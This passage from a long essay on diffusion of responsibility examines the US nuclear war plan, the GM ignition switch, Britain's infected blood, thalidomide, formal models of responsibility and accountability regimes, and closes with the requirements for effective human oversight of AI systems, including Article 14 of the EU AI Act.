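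Raising D from 90% to 99% doubles the number of weapons, and lowering it to 70% cuts the number by almost half. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, gave Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, the same figures in February 1961. A planner could therefore double the bombs falling on a country by changing one number, without considering how many more people would die. The planners also counted damage from blast but not from fire, and gave a bomb that missed its target a score of zero. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese."

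Burke was one of several senior critics. General George Decker of the Army and Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded forces in the Pacific, also thought the destruction excessive. David Shoup, who led the Marine Corps, reportedly asked whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan." Some objections were about fallout on allies and American troops, and Burke was also trying to stop the Air Force from taking control of the Navy's weapons. Still, at least some of the group saw the problem.

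Few of those involved seem to have thought the scale of the killing was theirs to decide. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that Power was unimpressed by the criticism and decided to continue with "existing guidance", which came from the Chiefs. The Chiefs told Kennedy that the choice of targets followed a presidential decision of February 1960. Eisenhower, who had made that decision, passed on Kistiakowsky's criticisms as he was leaving office. But a president could have rejected the plan.

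The plan changed slowly. A new version in August 1962 gave the president five options, all of them enormous, and he didn't get truly limited ones until the late 1970s or early 1980s. Burr (2020) writes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that the target planners in Nebraska largely escaped civilian scrutiny until the mid-1980s. The largest cuts came after 1989, when the Pentagon removed more than a third of the targets. The Soviet army's withdrawal from Eastern Europe accounted for only about 10% of the targets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Officials removed the rest because they interpreted the president's guidance more realistically and began to count effects such as fallout. This suggests that leaving those effects out had made the plan larger.

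The record supports the view that senior officials knew of the harm and accepted it, and contradicts the view that they had not noticed it. They did not want the war, but they accepted a risk of these deaths because they believed the threat would prevent a Soviet attack. For that purpose, a high toll among Soviet citizens could seem useful. That defence doesn't cover deaths in Finland, which would deter nobody in Moscow. The Army and Navy wanted limits on bursts at ground level, which produce the most fallout, but the Air Force saw no need for further limits. At lower levels, the planners' scoring system supports the view that organisations fail to count some harms. The way each office relied on a decision made elsewhere supports the view that dividing decisions weakens responsibility.

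Ellsberg, who drank beer with some of the planners in the evenings, did not find them callous and wrote that they were "not evil, in any ordinary, or extraordinary, sense." Plainer language did not make later planners gentler. In 1964, the Joint Staff discussed using "population loss as the primary yardstick" for destroying an enemy society, although it isn't known whether the idea entered the war plan.

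### The General Motors ignition switch

In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began selling small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn it out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. GM didn't recall the cars until February 2014. It admitted that the switch had caused at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM's compensation fund for victims later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

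GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He and his team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. They found that many employees had known for years that the cars stalled, but that the engineers handling the problem had not realised the airbags in the stalled cars were also disabled. These engineers classed stalling as a "customer convenience" issue, so they treated it with little urgency.

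In 2005 GM closed an engineering inquiry into the switch because none of the proposed remedies offered an "acceptable business case". One would have cost about 90 cents a car and saved 10 to 15 cents in warranty repairs. GM's calculation left out deaths, which Ford's Pinto memorandum had at least priced. The company's vocabulary probably didn't help. In a 2008 training presentation, GM told staff not to write words such as "defect" or "deathtrap", and suggested saying that a part "does not perform to design".

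Several people could have solved the problem. Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002 although it was weaker than GM's specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger version without changing the part number. Investigators then couldn't understand why newer cars stalled less often, and they didn't compare the old and new switches. In November 2004 other engineers had taken possible solutions to two committees, which did nothing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Valukas described a habit called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then doesn't act on it.

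Hardly anyone at GM seems to have regarded the decision as theirs. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he couldn't identify "any actual decision-maker" (quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*). He also described a "cabining of responsibility, the sense that someone else is responsible" (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). This is close to what Thompson means by many hands, although the engineer who approved a weak switch and then quietly changed it can be identified.

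People outside GM connected the ignition switch to the airbag failures. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a crash that had killed two teenagers suggested that the switch had disabled the airbags. His report reached GM's files, but nobody acted on it. The decisive discovery came in a lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in 2010, when their engineer took apart an old switch and a replacement and found that the parts inside were different. In the last phase of GM's own investigation, emails from the supplier showed when the change had been made, according to *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (Thompson, 2014).

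Valukas found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up. The Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation* points out that GM had paid for his report. Critics doubted that the company had been so ignorant. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* recalled that GM lost a 1976 court case in which the judge treated stalling as an obvious safety hazard, and complained that Valukas had ignored 2,004 reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed with regulators. Those reports show that GM had plenty of material to investigate, but they covered every kind of crash in the affected models, so they don't show that anyone had linked the deaths to the switch.

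In 2015, GM paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. It admitted that some of its staff had known by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that it had not told the regulator until February 2014. For those two years, the record supports the view that people knew of the harm and chose to let it continue. For the decade before, it mostly supports a failure to notice, made worse by committees in which nobody had to act. Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, which suggests that people expected to hear things they didn't want in writing. Numbing explains little here, because until late in the story most of the engineers saw no deaths to respond to, and the number GM eventually acknowledged was small.

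### Infected blood in Britain

Between the 1970s and 1991, Britain's National Health Service gave more than 30,000 people blood or blood products that infected them with HIV or hepatitis viruses. About 3,000 had died by May 2024, when the retired judge Brian Langstaff published the report of a public inquiry. He concluded that the disaster "was not an accident", because doctors, the blood services and successive governments had not put patients' safety first.

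The most dangerous product was a clotting concentrate for people with haemophilia. Manufacturers made each batch from the plasma of thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate the whole batch. Britain imported much of its supply from the United States, where companies paid donors, including prisoners. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders caught HIV, about 380 of them children. Treloar's was a boarding school that treated boys with haemophilia on site. Of the 122 who attended between 1970 and 1987, only about 30 were still alive when Langstaff reported.

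Doctors knew before the health service began in 1948 that blood could transmit hepatitis. The risk of AIDS became known later, while there was still time to act. On 9 May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who directed England's centre for monitoring infectious diseases, wrote to the health department. He recommended withdrawing all products made from American blood donated after 1978, until the risk was clearer. In July an expert committee advised against this because its members thought that Britain couldn't replace the supply and that the risk didn't justify withdrawal.

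Withdrawing the concentrate would have harmed patients, because untreated bleeding can cripple or kill and the concentrate let people treat themselves at home. But doctors could have reduced the risk without withdrawing it completely. They could have postponed operations that weren't urgent and given many patients cryoprecipitate, an older and less convenient treatment made from the blood of far fewer donors. Many patients couldn't weigh the risk for themselves because their doctors didn't tell them about it.

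Ministers said in 1983 that there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted AIDS. The statement was literally true but left out how likely transmission was. Later governments insisted for years that patients had received "the best treatment available". Governments used these phrases to answer people who had already asked about a danger, unlike the mild label at GM, which had led engineers to misjudge one.

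Ministers, the medicines regulator and doctors could each have reduced the harm. The health department left treatment decisions to doctors, many of whom followed a few leading specialists. One of these specialists, Arthur Bloom of Cardiff, reassured patients in May 1983 that he knew of no proven case of AIDS among British haemophiliacs, although one of his own patients probably had it. Kenneth Clarke, then health minister, told the inquiry that he had not been directly responsible for blood products, which a junior minister had handled.

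Safer heat-treated concentrates largely ended the HIV infections in 1985, when Britain also began testing donated blood for the virus. It did not start screening blood for hepatitis C until September 1991, nearly two years after Japan. The government set up the inquiry only in 2017, after decades of campaigning by victims and their families. In October 2024 it set aside £11.8 billion for compensation. In July 2025 Langstaff published a further report criticising the compensation scheme. Only about 460 people had received their full payments, and the government had designed the scheme with little involvement from the people it was for.

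Of the four explanations, the idea that statistical victims arouse too little feeling fits this record worst, because haemophilia doctors treated the same people for years and knew them by name. The record strongly supports the view that officials and doctors knew of the risk and accepted it, at least for hepatitis, and for AIDS from mid-1983. They may sincerely have thought the treatment was worth the risk, but they decided this for patients who didn't know there was a decision to make. Officials also deferred to doctors, and doctors to specialists, which supports the view that dividing decisions weakens responsibility.

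Langstaff found that officials later hid much of the truth "to save face and to save expense", and that someone deliberately destroyed some of the health department's files. He did not think a small group had planned the concealment. We can't infer from the concealment what the doctors intended in 1983, because people may hide mistakes as readily as deliberate decisions.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

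In September 1960 the American drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a month earlier. Under the law of the time, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In November, just before the deadline, Kelsey wrote that the application was incomplete.

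Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed unborn children, and no one has shown that Richardson-Merrell knew. She objected that the company's evidence of safety was poor. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, read part of the application and called it "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". The company kept sending more material, and each time Kelsey asked for better evidence, which restarted the 60-day review period. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in people taking the drug. She asked the company about this, and in May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

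Richardson-Merrell contacted Kelsey and her superiors dozens of times, but her superiors supported her. In November 1961 German doctors connected thalidomide with babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them because the company had given doctors millions of tablets as "investigational" samples, which Kelsey had no power to prevent.

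Kelsey may have acted partly because she alone held the decision. If she had done nothing for 60 days, the drug would have gone on sale, so she couldn't tell herself that her choice made no difference. That supports the view that people take more care when the outcome depends on them. It also counts against the idea that officials need to picture victims or see a death toll before they will act, since Kelsey had no victims to picture and nobody had given her an estimate of how many there might be.

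But she had other advantages. The law required the company to show that its drug was safe, whereas the engineers who opposed launching Challenger had to prove that launching was dangerous. Kelsey also had relevant training. During the Second World War, she and her husband had found that rabbit foetuses could not break down quinine as adult rabbits can. A chemist and a pharmacologist at the FDA reviewed the application with her, and both found faults in it. We can't tell from the case which of these mattered most.

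In the spring of 1960, a few months before she arrived, the FDA had approved MER/29, a cholesterol drug from the same company, over the objection of one of its own pharmacologists. The drug caused cataracts in hundreds of people, and Richardson-Merrell later pleaded no contest to charges that it had given the agency false data. The FDA assigned applications to individual reviewers then too, so having a named reviewer does not guarantee safety, particularly if a company is willing to lie.

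### Why such cases can mislead

Inquiries rarely investigate warnings that came to nothing, so cases like these make warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose a company sells 1,000 products, ten of which will kill people, and employees write alarmed memos about nine of the deadly products and roughly 50 of the harmless ones. Someone who studies only the disasters will find a memo in 90% of them. But when an official received one of these memos, the chance that the product was deadly was only about 15% (9 in 59). Those odds are a weaker excuse for ignoring the memo than they may seem, because a 15% chance that a product will kill people is ample reason to test it.

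Kelsey's case has the opposite problem, because she is famous for a refusal that turned out to be right. Delaying a good drug also harms patients, but they die of their disease and nobody connects their deaths with the reviewer's decision. In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring proof that a drug worked and the FDA's explicit approval before it went on sale. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Others dispute his estimates, but a fair test of cautious reviewers would have to count the patients harmed by delays.

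Knowing an outcome also changes how people judge the events that led to it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those who had learned that the British won put it at 57%, even though he had asked them to judge only from the events before the outcome.

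Hindsight affects judgements of blame too. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, one group judged in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it necessary. A second group heard that a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Both groups had the same information about the risk, and the experimenters had told the second group to ignore the outcome.

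The record of the nuclear plan is less vulnerable to hindsight, because the war never happened and the objections were made before anyone knew that it wouldn't. But the record is biased in another way, because the government chooses which papers to release and has never declassified a complete version of the plan.

Witnesses' accounts can also be unreliable. Officials have the same reason to claim ignorance after a disaster that Lucas had after Challenger, and critics can have motives too. Ellsberg had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades when he published his account, and this may have influenced what he remembered and emphasised. The Chiefs' own figures are valuable because they confirm part of his account without depending on his memory.

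Papers written before the outcome are usually better evidence than later testimony. Galbraith's letter proves that the health department had a warning in May 1983, whatever anyone remembered afterwards. But the people with the most to hide have the most reason to destroy files or keep no notes of a meeting, so the surviving papers tend to make organisations look as if they knew less than they did.

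## Whether an organisation can be arranged so that someone is responsible

Suppose a minister wants to redesign the fumigant board so that exactly one person is responsible for whatever it decides. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that if officials act one after another, this is possible only if one of them ends up with the power to decide alone.

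### The president's veto

The proof covers procedures in which people act in turn and everyone knows what the others have already done. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Naumov and Tao base this on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. They cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for it, although he stated the principle in 1969 to argue against it.

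A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more people can be responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao's main example is how the United States makes laws. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, and each can blame the other.

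This treats Congress as a single person who can always override a veto. But an override takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a Congress that narrowly passed a bill may be unable to override a veto of it.

In the simplified version, Congress is also what Naumov and Tao call a dictator, because it can secure either outcome from the start, by rejecting the bill or by passing it and overriding any veto. They compare this procedure with three others.

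| Procedure | Can one party secure any outcome from the start? | Can two parties be responsible for one outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Yes, Congress | Yes, when a vetoed bill dies |
| Articles of Confederation, with no president | Yes, Congress | No |
| Colonies where the English king could veto bills | No | Yes, when a bill becomes law |
| Invented procedure with an assembly, a governor and a king | No | No |

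In the invented procedure, the assembly sends a bill it has passed to either the governor or the king. The governor can return it to the assembly for a final vote or send it on to the king. Nobody controls the outcome from the start, but whoever decides last can accept or reject the bill alone. Naumov and Tao call such a procedure an elected dictatorship, and their main theorem is that every procedure without diffusion of responsibility is one.

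Suppose one official can refuse a licence or pass the decision to a second official. If the second grants the licence, both are responsible, since either could have refused it. For only the second to be responsible, the first must lose the power to refuse and keep only the power to choose who decides. More generally, anyone who could have ruled out an outcome that a later person chose shares responsibility for it. To make one person solely responsible, an organisation must therefore keep every outcome open until the last person chooses.

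With only two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start. They compete for the final say, and exactly one of them gets it. In any such contest where both players can see every move, one has a strategy that always wins.

A minister who wanted to avoid all diffusion of responsibility would have to give up most safeguards, because any second person with a veto shares responsibility for what she lets through. Giving them up would usually be a mistake. Suppose an official deciding alone would approve a harmful licence 30% of the time. If two officials must both sign, and each judges independently and as carefully as before, they will approve it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Requiring the second signature makes approval of a harmful licence more likely only if sharing the decision makes each official careless enough to approve more than about 55% of harmful licences (since 0.55² is about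 0.3).

### When nobody is responsible

Naumov and Tao leave out simultaneous ballots. They point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictatorship, but under their definition it does so by making nobody responsible, because no single voter could have guaranteed a different result. This is a responsibility void, which computer scientists also call a responsibility gap.

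Voting in turn does not always make someone responsible. Suppose the eight officials vote aloud, one after another. Renewal needs five votes, so an official can guarantee refusal only by casting the fourth no.

| Order of the votes | Result | Who could have guaranteed refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight yes | Renewed, 8–0 | Nobody |
| Four yes, three no, one yes | Renewed, 5–3 | The last official |
| Three no, five yes | Renewed, 5–3 | All five who voted yes |

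A unanimous board seems no less responsible than a divided one. Braham and van Hees's test gives a more sensible answer here because it counts all eight votes in a unanimous decision as causes.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a void with worse consequences. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and then the governor both support it. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes a prisoner who later proves to be innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused too. The governor could not grant clemency once the board had refused. Neither is responsible by the strict definition, even though the board's refusal made the execution certain. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival account in which people are responsible for outcomes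 their acts guarantee, which would make the board responsible. Some voids therefore come from the definition of responsibility and not from the organisation.

The order in which people act can determine who is responsible. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a salsa team of one woman and two men must present a man and a woman in matching colours. If all three dress separately and clash, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If the woman dresses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible for a clash. If she dresses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible. An agency could similarly have its safety reviewer decide last, when she can see everyone else's findings.

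Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a large organisation for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard, even if each person acts only once and in a fixed order. With 30 people who each say yes or no, there are over a billion combinations. If a method could quickly check every such procedure, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A board of eight is still easy to check, because a laptop can go through its 256 combinations immediately.

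Braham and van Hees studied groups that decide by voting on separate criteria, such as the panel that renewed a licence all three of its members opposed. Jiang and Naumov summarise the result as showing that, without a dictator, such a group must accept either responsibility voids or "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. One office might answer for the finding that the grain is needed and another for the finding that the risk is acceptable. If nobody's part includes the deaths, fragmentation also leaves no one to answer for them.

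The formal definitions also distinguish between two experiments, both of which psychologists would describe as diffusion of responsibility. Each of Darley and Latané's bystanders could have fetched help, so each was responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense. In the groups that Falk and colleagues gave eight mice, no member could save the mice alone, so no member was responsible. In both experiments, people behaved worse in groups than they did alone. A minister therefore can't assume that giving more people the power to stop a harm will make any of them use it.

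### Responsibility for the design

Thompson thinks individual blame can't account for all of a disaster, so he proposes making particular people responsible for an organisation's structure before anything goes wrong. They would watch how it makes decisions and change its procedures, or recommend changes. If they neglected this, it would be clear whom to blame.

Thompson wants such overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these aims conflict. Much of what an overseer needs to know comes from friends inside the organisation, and she may not want to upset them.

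One of Thompson's examples is the American agency that both promoted offshore drilling and regulated its safety before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. The government later split the agency into three. Thompson also favours an advisory council of citizens, who would give more weight to the public and be readier to challenge experts. Another of his examples is the credit rating system before the financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they wanted to sell and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the ratings. The Senate voted to have an independent board choose the agency for each new security, but Congress dropped the idea from the final law.

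For the fumigant, this might mean taking responsibility for safety away from the officials whose job is to increase the grain supply, and creating a council with members who can speak for the handlers. Thompson acknowledges the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people. If the council could block a licence, it would share responsibility for every licence it let through. He replies that the new people would have no task except oversight and no conflicting interests. This is still a kind of fragmentation, but it is deliberate and makes considering the deaths part of someone's job.

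Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. It reported that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson argues that nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it decided and what else she could have done, though he doesn't insist on publishing names or punishing anyone. The commission recommended a single director of national intelligence. Congress created the post but never gave its holder enough power over budgets and staff, so the director became answerable for agencies he couldn't control.

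Thompson calls his cases illustrative sketches, and they don't test whether his overseers would prevent disasters. The agency that regulated drilling was also an overseer, and it failed.

### What accountability does to judgement

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in "Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (1999). They found that having to explain themselves makes people more careful and self-critical mainly when they learn of it before forming an opinion, and when the people they must answer to are well informed, want accuracy and haven't revealed their own views. People who know what their audience thinks tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right.

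In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, participants read evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict, and those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to, gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before they started reading didn't make this mistake. A public inquiry ten years after a decision will therefore do little to improve an official's judgement unless she expects it when she starts reading the evidence.

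Accountability can also make people timid. In a 1994 experiment, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to act as regulators of a drug that would save some patients and kill others. Participants tolerated more risk from a drug already on the market than from a new one, and having to justify their decisions increased the difference. It also made them more inclined to delay the decision or leave it to someone else. The fumigant already has a licence, so making the officials more accountable might make them more likely to renew it.

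Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it was better to judge people on how they reached a decision than on how it turned out. But in a forecasting tournament reported in 2017, people judged on the accuracy of their forecasts did better than people judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Welton Chang, Tetlock and three colleagues had randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those judged on their reasoning did share more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters could learn from their results because they answered many questions and soon found out whether they had been right. A licensing board makes fewer decisions and may wait years to learn whether they led to deaths, so it will usually have to judge its members on their reasoning.

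### Britain's experiment with bankers

After the financial crisis, British regulators punished very few senior bankers. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making." The government responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and was later extended to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and larger firms must keep a map showing that every important area has someone responsible for it. Regulators can punish a manager if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

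Under the original law, the manager would have had to prove that she had taken such steps. Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in 2016, before any manager had to meet it.

Two cases show how the regime works. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. The same year, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready for the move without properly checking whether its subcontractors were ready too. Abarca was at the end of the kind of chain of summaries that March and Simon described, and the regime held him responsible for not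 asking what evidence the summaries were based on.

When the Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group. The small number of penalties could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are difficult to prove. The regime has certainly made it harder for a bank to say that nobody was in charge, but there is much less evidence that it has prevented harm.

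### Reports without names

Opponents of blame argue that it leads people to hide information an organisation needs to prevent the next disaster. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

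Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. Reformers in other industries often admire this system, but even it doesn't rule out blame entirely, because the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

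In a 2000 study of these reports, Michael Morris and Paul Moore found that commercial pilots describing near-accidents drew fewer lessons than private pilots about what they themselves should have done differently. Morris and Moore attribute this to commercial pilots having to answer to an employer. The two groups also differ in training and experience, but the result is what one would expect if accountability made people defensive.

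Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that hospital nursing teams with better leaders recorded higher rates of medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. She had studied only eight units, but if she was right, a manager who punished units for their recorded errors would have punished some of the best ones. The fumigant board has a similar problem. If hospitals or spraying firms expect trouble for every poisoning they report, the agency will hear of fewer poisonings.

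Safety experts don't generally want to abolish blame. In the 1990s the psychologist James Reason described a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without fear but know that some conduct is unacceptable. One common test is whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will probably achieve little. The test is weak when everyone has come to accept something dangerous, as NASA's engineers accepted damaged O-rings, because anyone else would have done the same.

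### Had British hospitals gone too far?

English juries convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. A public inquiry led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall reported in September 2026 on why the hospital hadn't acted sooner. Letby says she is innocent, and dozens of scientists have questioned the evidence against her (Melley, 2026, *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies*). The inquiry assumed the convictions were correct. If they were wrong, its claim that the hospital could have saved babies from her would be false, but some of its criticism would still hold, because a hospital has to respond to a serious suspicion before anyone knows whether it is true.

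Thirlwall found errors by nurses, doctors and managers, and a "complete failure at all levels" to start child protection procedures. Any of several people could have started them, just as any of the bystanders who heard a seizure could have helped.

According to Lowden (2026), in *Thirlwall Inquiry*, Thirlwall also counted the "no blame" culture of the National Health Service (NHS) among its wider failings. The law firm Bevan Brittan, in *Has the NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), interprets the inquiry as a warning that some organisations have become so intent on finding faults in the system that they no longer hold individuals to account. The firm doesn't think Thirlwall wants to bring back a punitive culture. It says a just culture should generally spare people from sanctions for human error, but not for risky or reckless conduct, or for failures of leadership.

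Bevan Brittan adds "system weaknesses" to the things that may justify sanctions. A system can't be sanctioned, so this makes sense only if somebody was responsible for it, as Thompson proposes. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* comes close to saying who that is in a hospital, because it makes senior managers responsible for ensuring "that the core purpose of the hospital is achieved", which includes providing enough qualified staff and dealing with problems that impair care. Regulators can stop doctors and nurses from practising after serious failings, but managers have had no equivalent regulator.

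The events at Chester are weaker evidence against the no-blame approach than they first appear. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) describes the inquiry's criticism of three executives for obstructing a police investigation and putting the hospital's reputation first. People who protect a reputation are usually afraid of blame. The managers also blamed individuals themselves when, in early 2017, they made the consultants who suspected Letby apologise to her. The hospital's leaders seem to have been slow to hold some people to account and quick with others, and a general instruction to blame people more, or to blame them less, would not have corrected that.

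The NHS already partly separates learning from blame at the national level. The Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) heard in January that the law protects the material gathered by the body that investigates safety problems across the health service. That body doesn't disclose the material in legal proceedings or name the hospitals or people who contribute, which should encourage witnesses to speak freely. But a hospital that suspects deliberate harm also needs another kind of investigation, because it has to identify a person quickly.

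Thirlwall's proposals include barring managers dismissed for serious misconduct from other NHS jobs. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry lists possible drawbacks of regulating managers, including vexatious complaints and a "chilling effect" from fear of sanctions. Ham thinks the report focuses so much on the three executives that it neglects the hospital's board, which was supposed to oversee them. If he is right, the people running an inquiry can stop looking too soon once they have found individuals to name, even when they want more accountability.

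### Answerable person or scapegoat

A person who is partly at fault can still be made a scapegoat. In 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital after a trainee doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, failed to recognise how ill he was. She had just returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed test results. Her errors were serious, but she had no control over the staffing or the computers. A jury convicted her of manslaughter in 2015, and in January 2018 the High Court removed her from the medical register. Many doctors said they would be less willing to write down their mistakes as a result. That August the Court of Appeal replaced her removal with a suspension.

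Her case shows why punishment can exceed fault. The public reacts to the size of the harm, however small each person's part in it. If only one person is available to blame, she is likely to get much more than her share. Naming one answerable official in advance makes it easier to blame that person too much, because everyone already knows who is answerable.

It is fairest to hold someone answerable for what she had the power, information and time to prevent. A new safety official on the fumigant board would meet this standard if she could suspend the licence, had access to the hospital reports and knew from her first day that she would have to explain her reasoning. If she could only write to the chairman, she would be responsible for very little, but he could still blame her after the deaths. It would also help if someone outside the board chose her, since officials who want the licence renewed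 might otherwise pick someone who won't object.

Appointing the safety official solves the volunteer's dilemma, because it settles who must ask about masks. It may also lead the other seven to stop asking. They should therefore keep their votes and be required to give their own reasons, even though on Naumov and Tao's definition this allows responsibility to overlap or disappear. The people who report poisonings, by contrast, should be able to describe an honest mistake without risking their jobs, because the safety official can't answer for deaths she never hears about.

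## How human overseers of AI systems perform and how responsible they feel

Someone who oversees an AI system needs much the same things as the fumigant board's safety official, who needed the power to suspend the licence, access to the hospital reports and enough time to use both. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when something has gone wrong and has enough control to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

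### What overseers are supposed to do

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, a standard or the law calls for it. An organisation has to explicitly assign them this job and train them for it.

If the fumigant agency used an AI system to search hospital reports for poisonings, a toxicologist could correct it when it misread a report. An engineer could look at six months of results and retrain it if it kept missing reports from one country. A compliance officer could order changes if it broke the agency's legal obligations. These are separate layers of oversight in the framework, because someone checking one report at a time may never notice a pattern across thousands.

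The easiest form of oversight is a handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. It is harder to detect errors that the system makes without any sign of trouble. The hardest task is to correct the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

A little arithmetic shows why that is hard. Suppose the system is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The overseer corrects a fraction d of its errors, but she also overrides a fraction f of its correct answers. The share of wrong answers that remains is

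e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and f is the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly overrides. If an overseer catches half the system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers, oversight reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 3.8%.

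| Errors by the system alone | Errors the overseer misses | Errors the overseer adds | Errors with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| 2% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The same overseer nearly halves the errors of a poor system but increases those of a good one by half. This comparison weights all errors equally. An overseer who adds many small errors may still be worth having if the errors she catches would have killed people.

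### Article 14

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Gaube and colleagues say its purpose is to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate.

Companies that make such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

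- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

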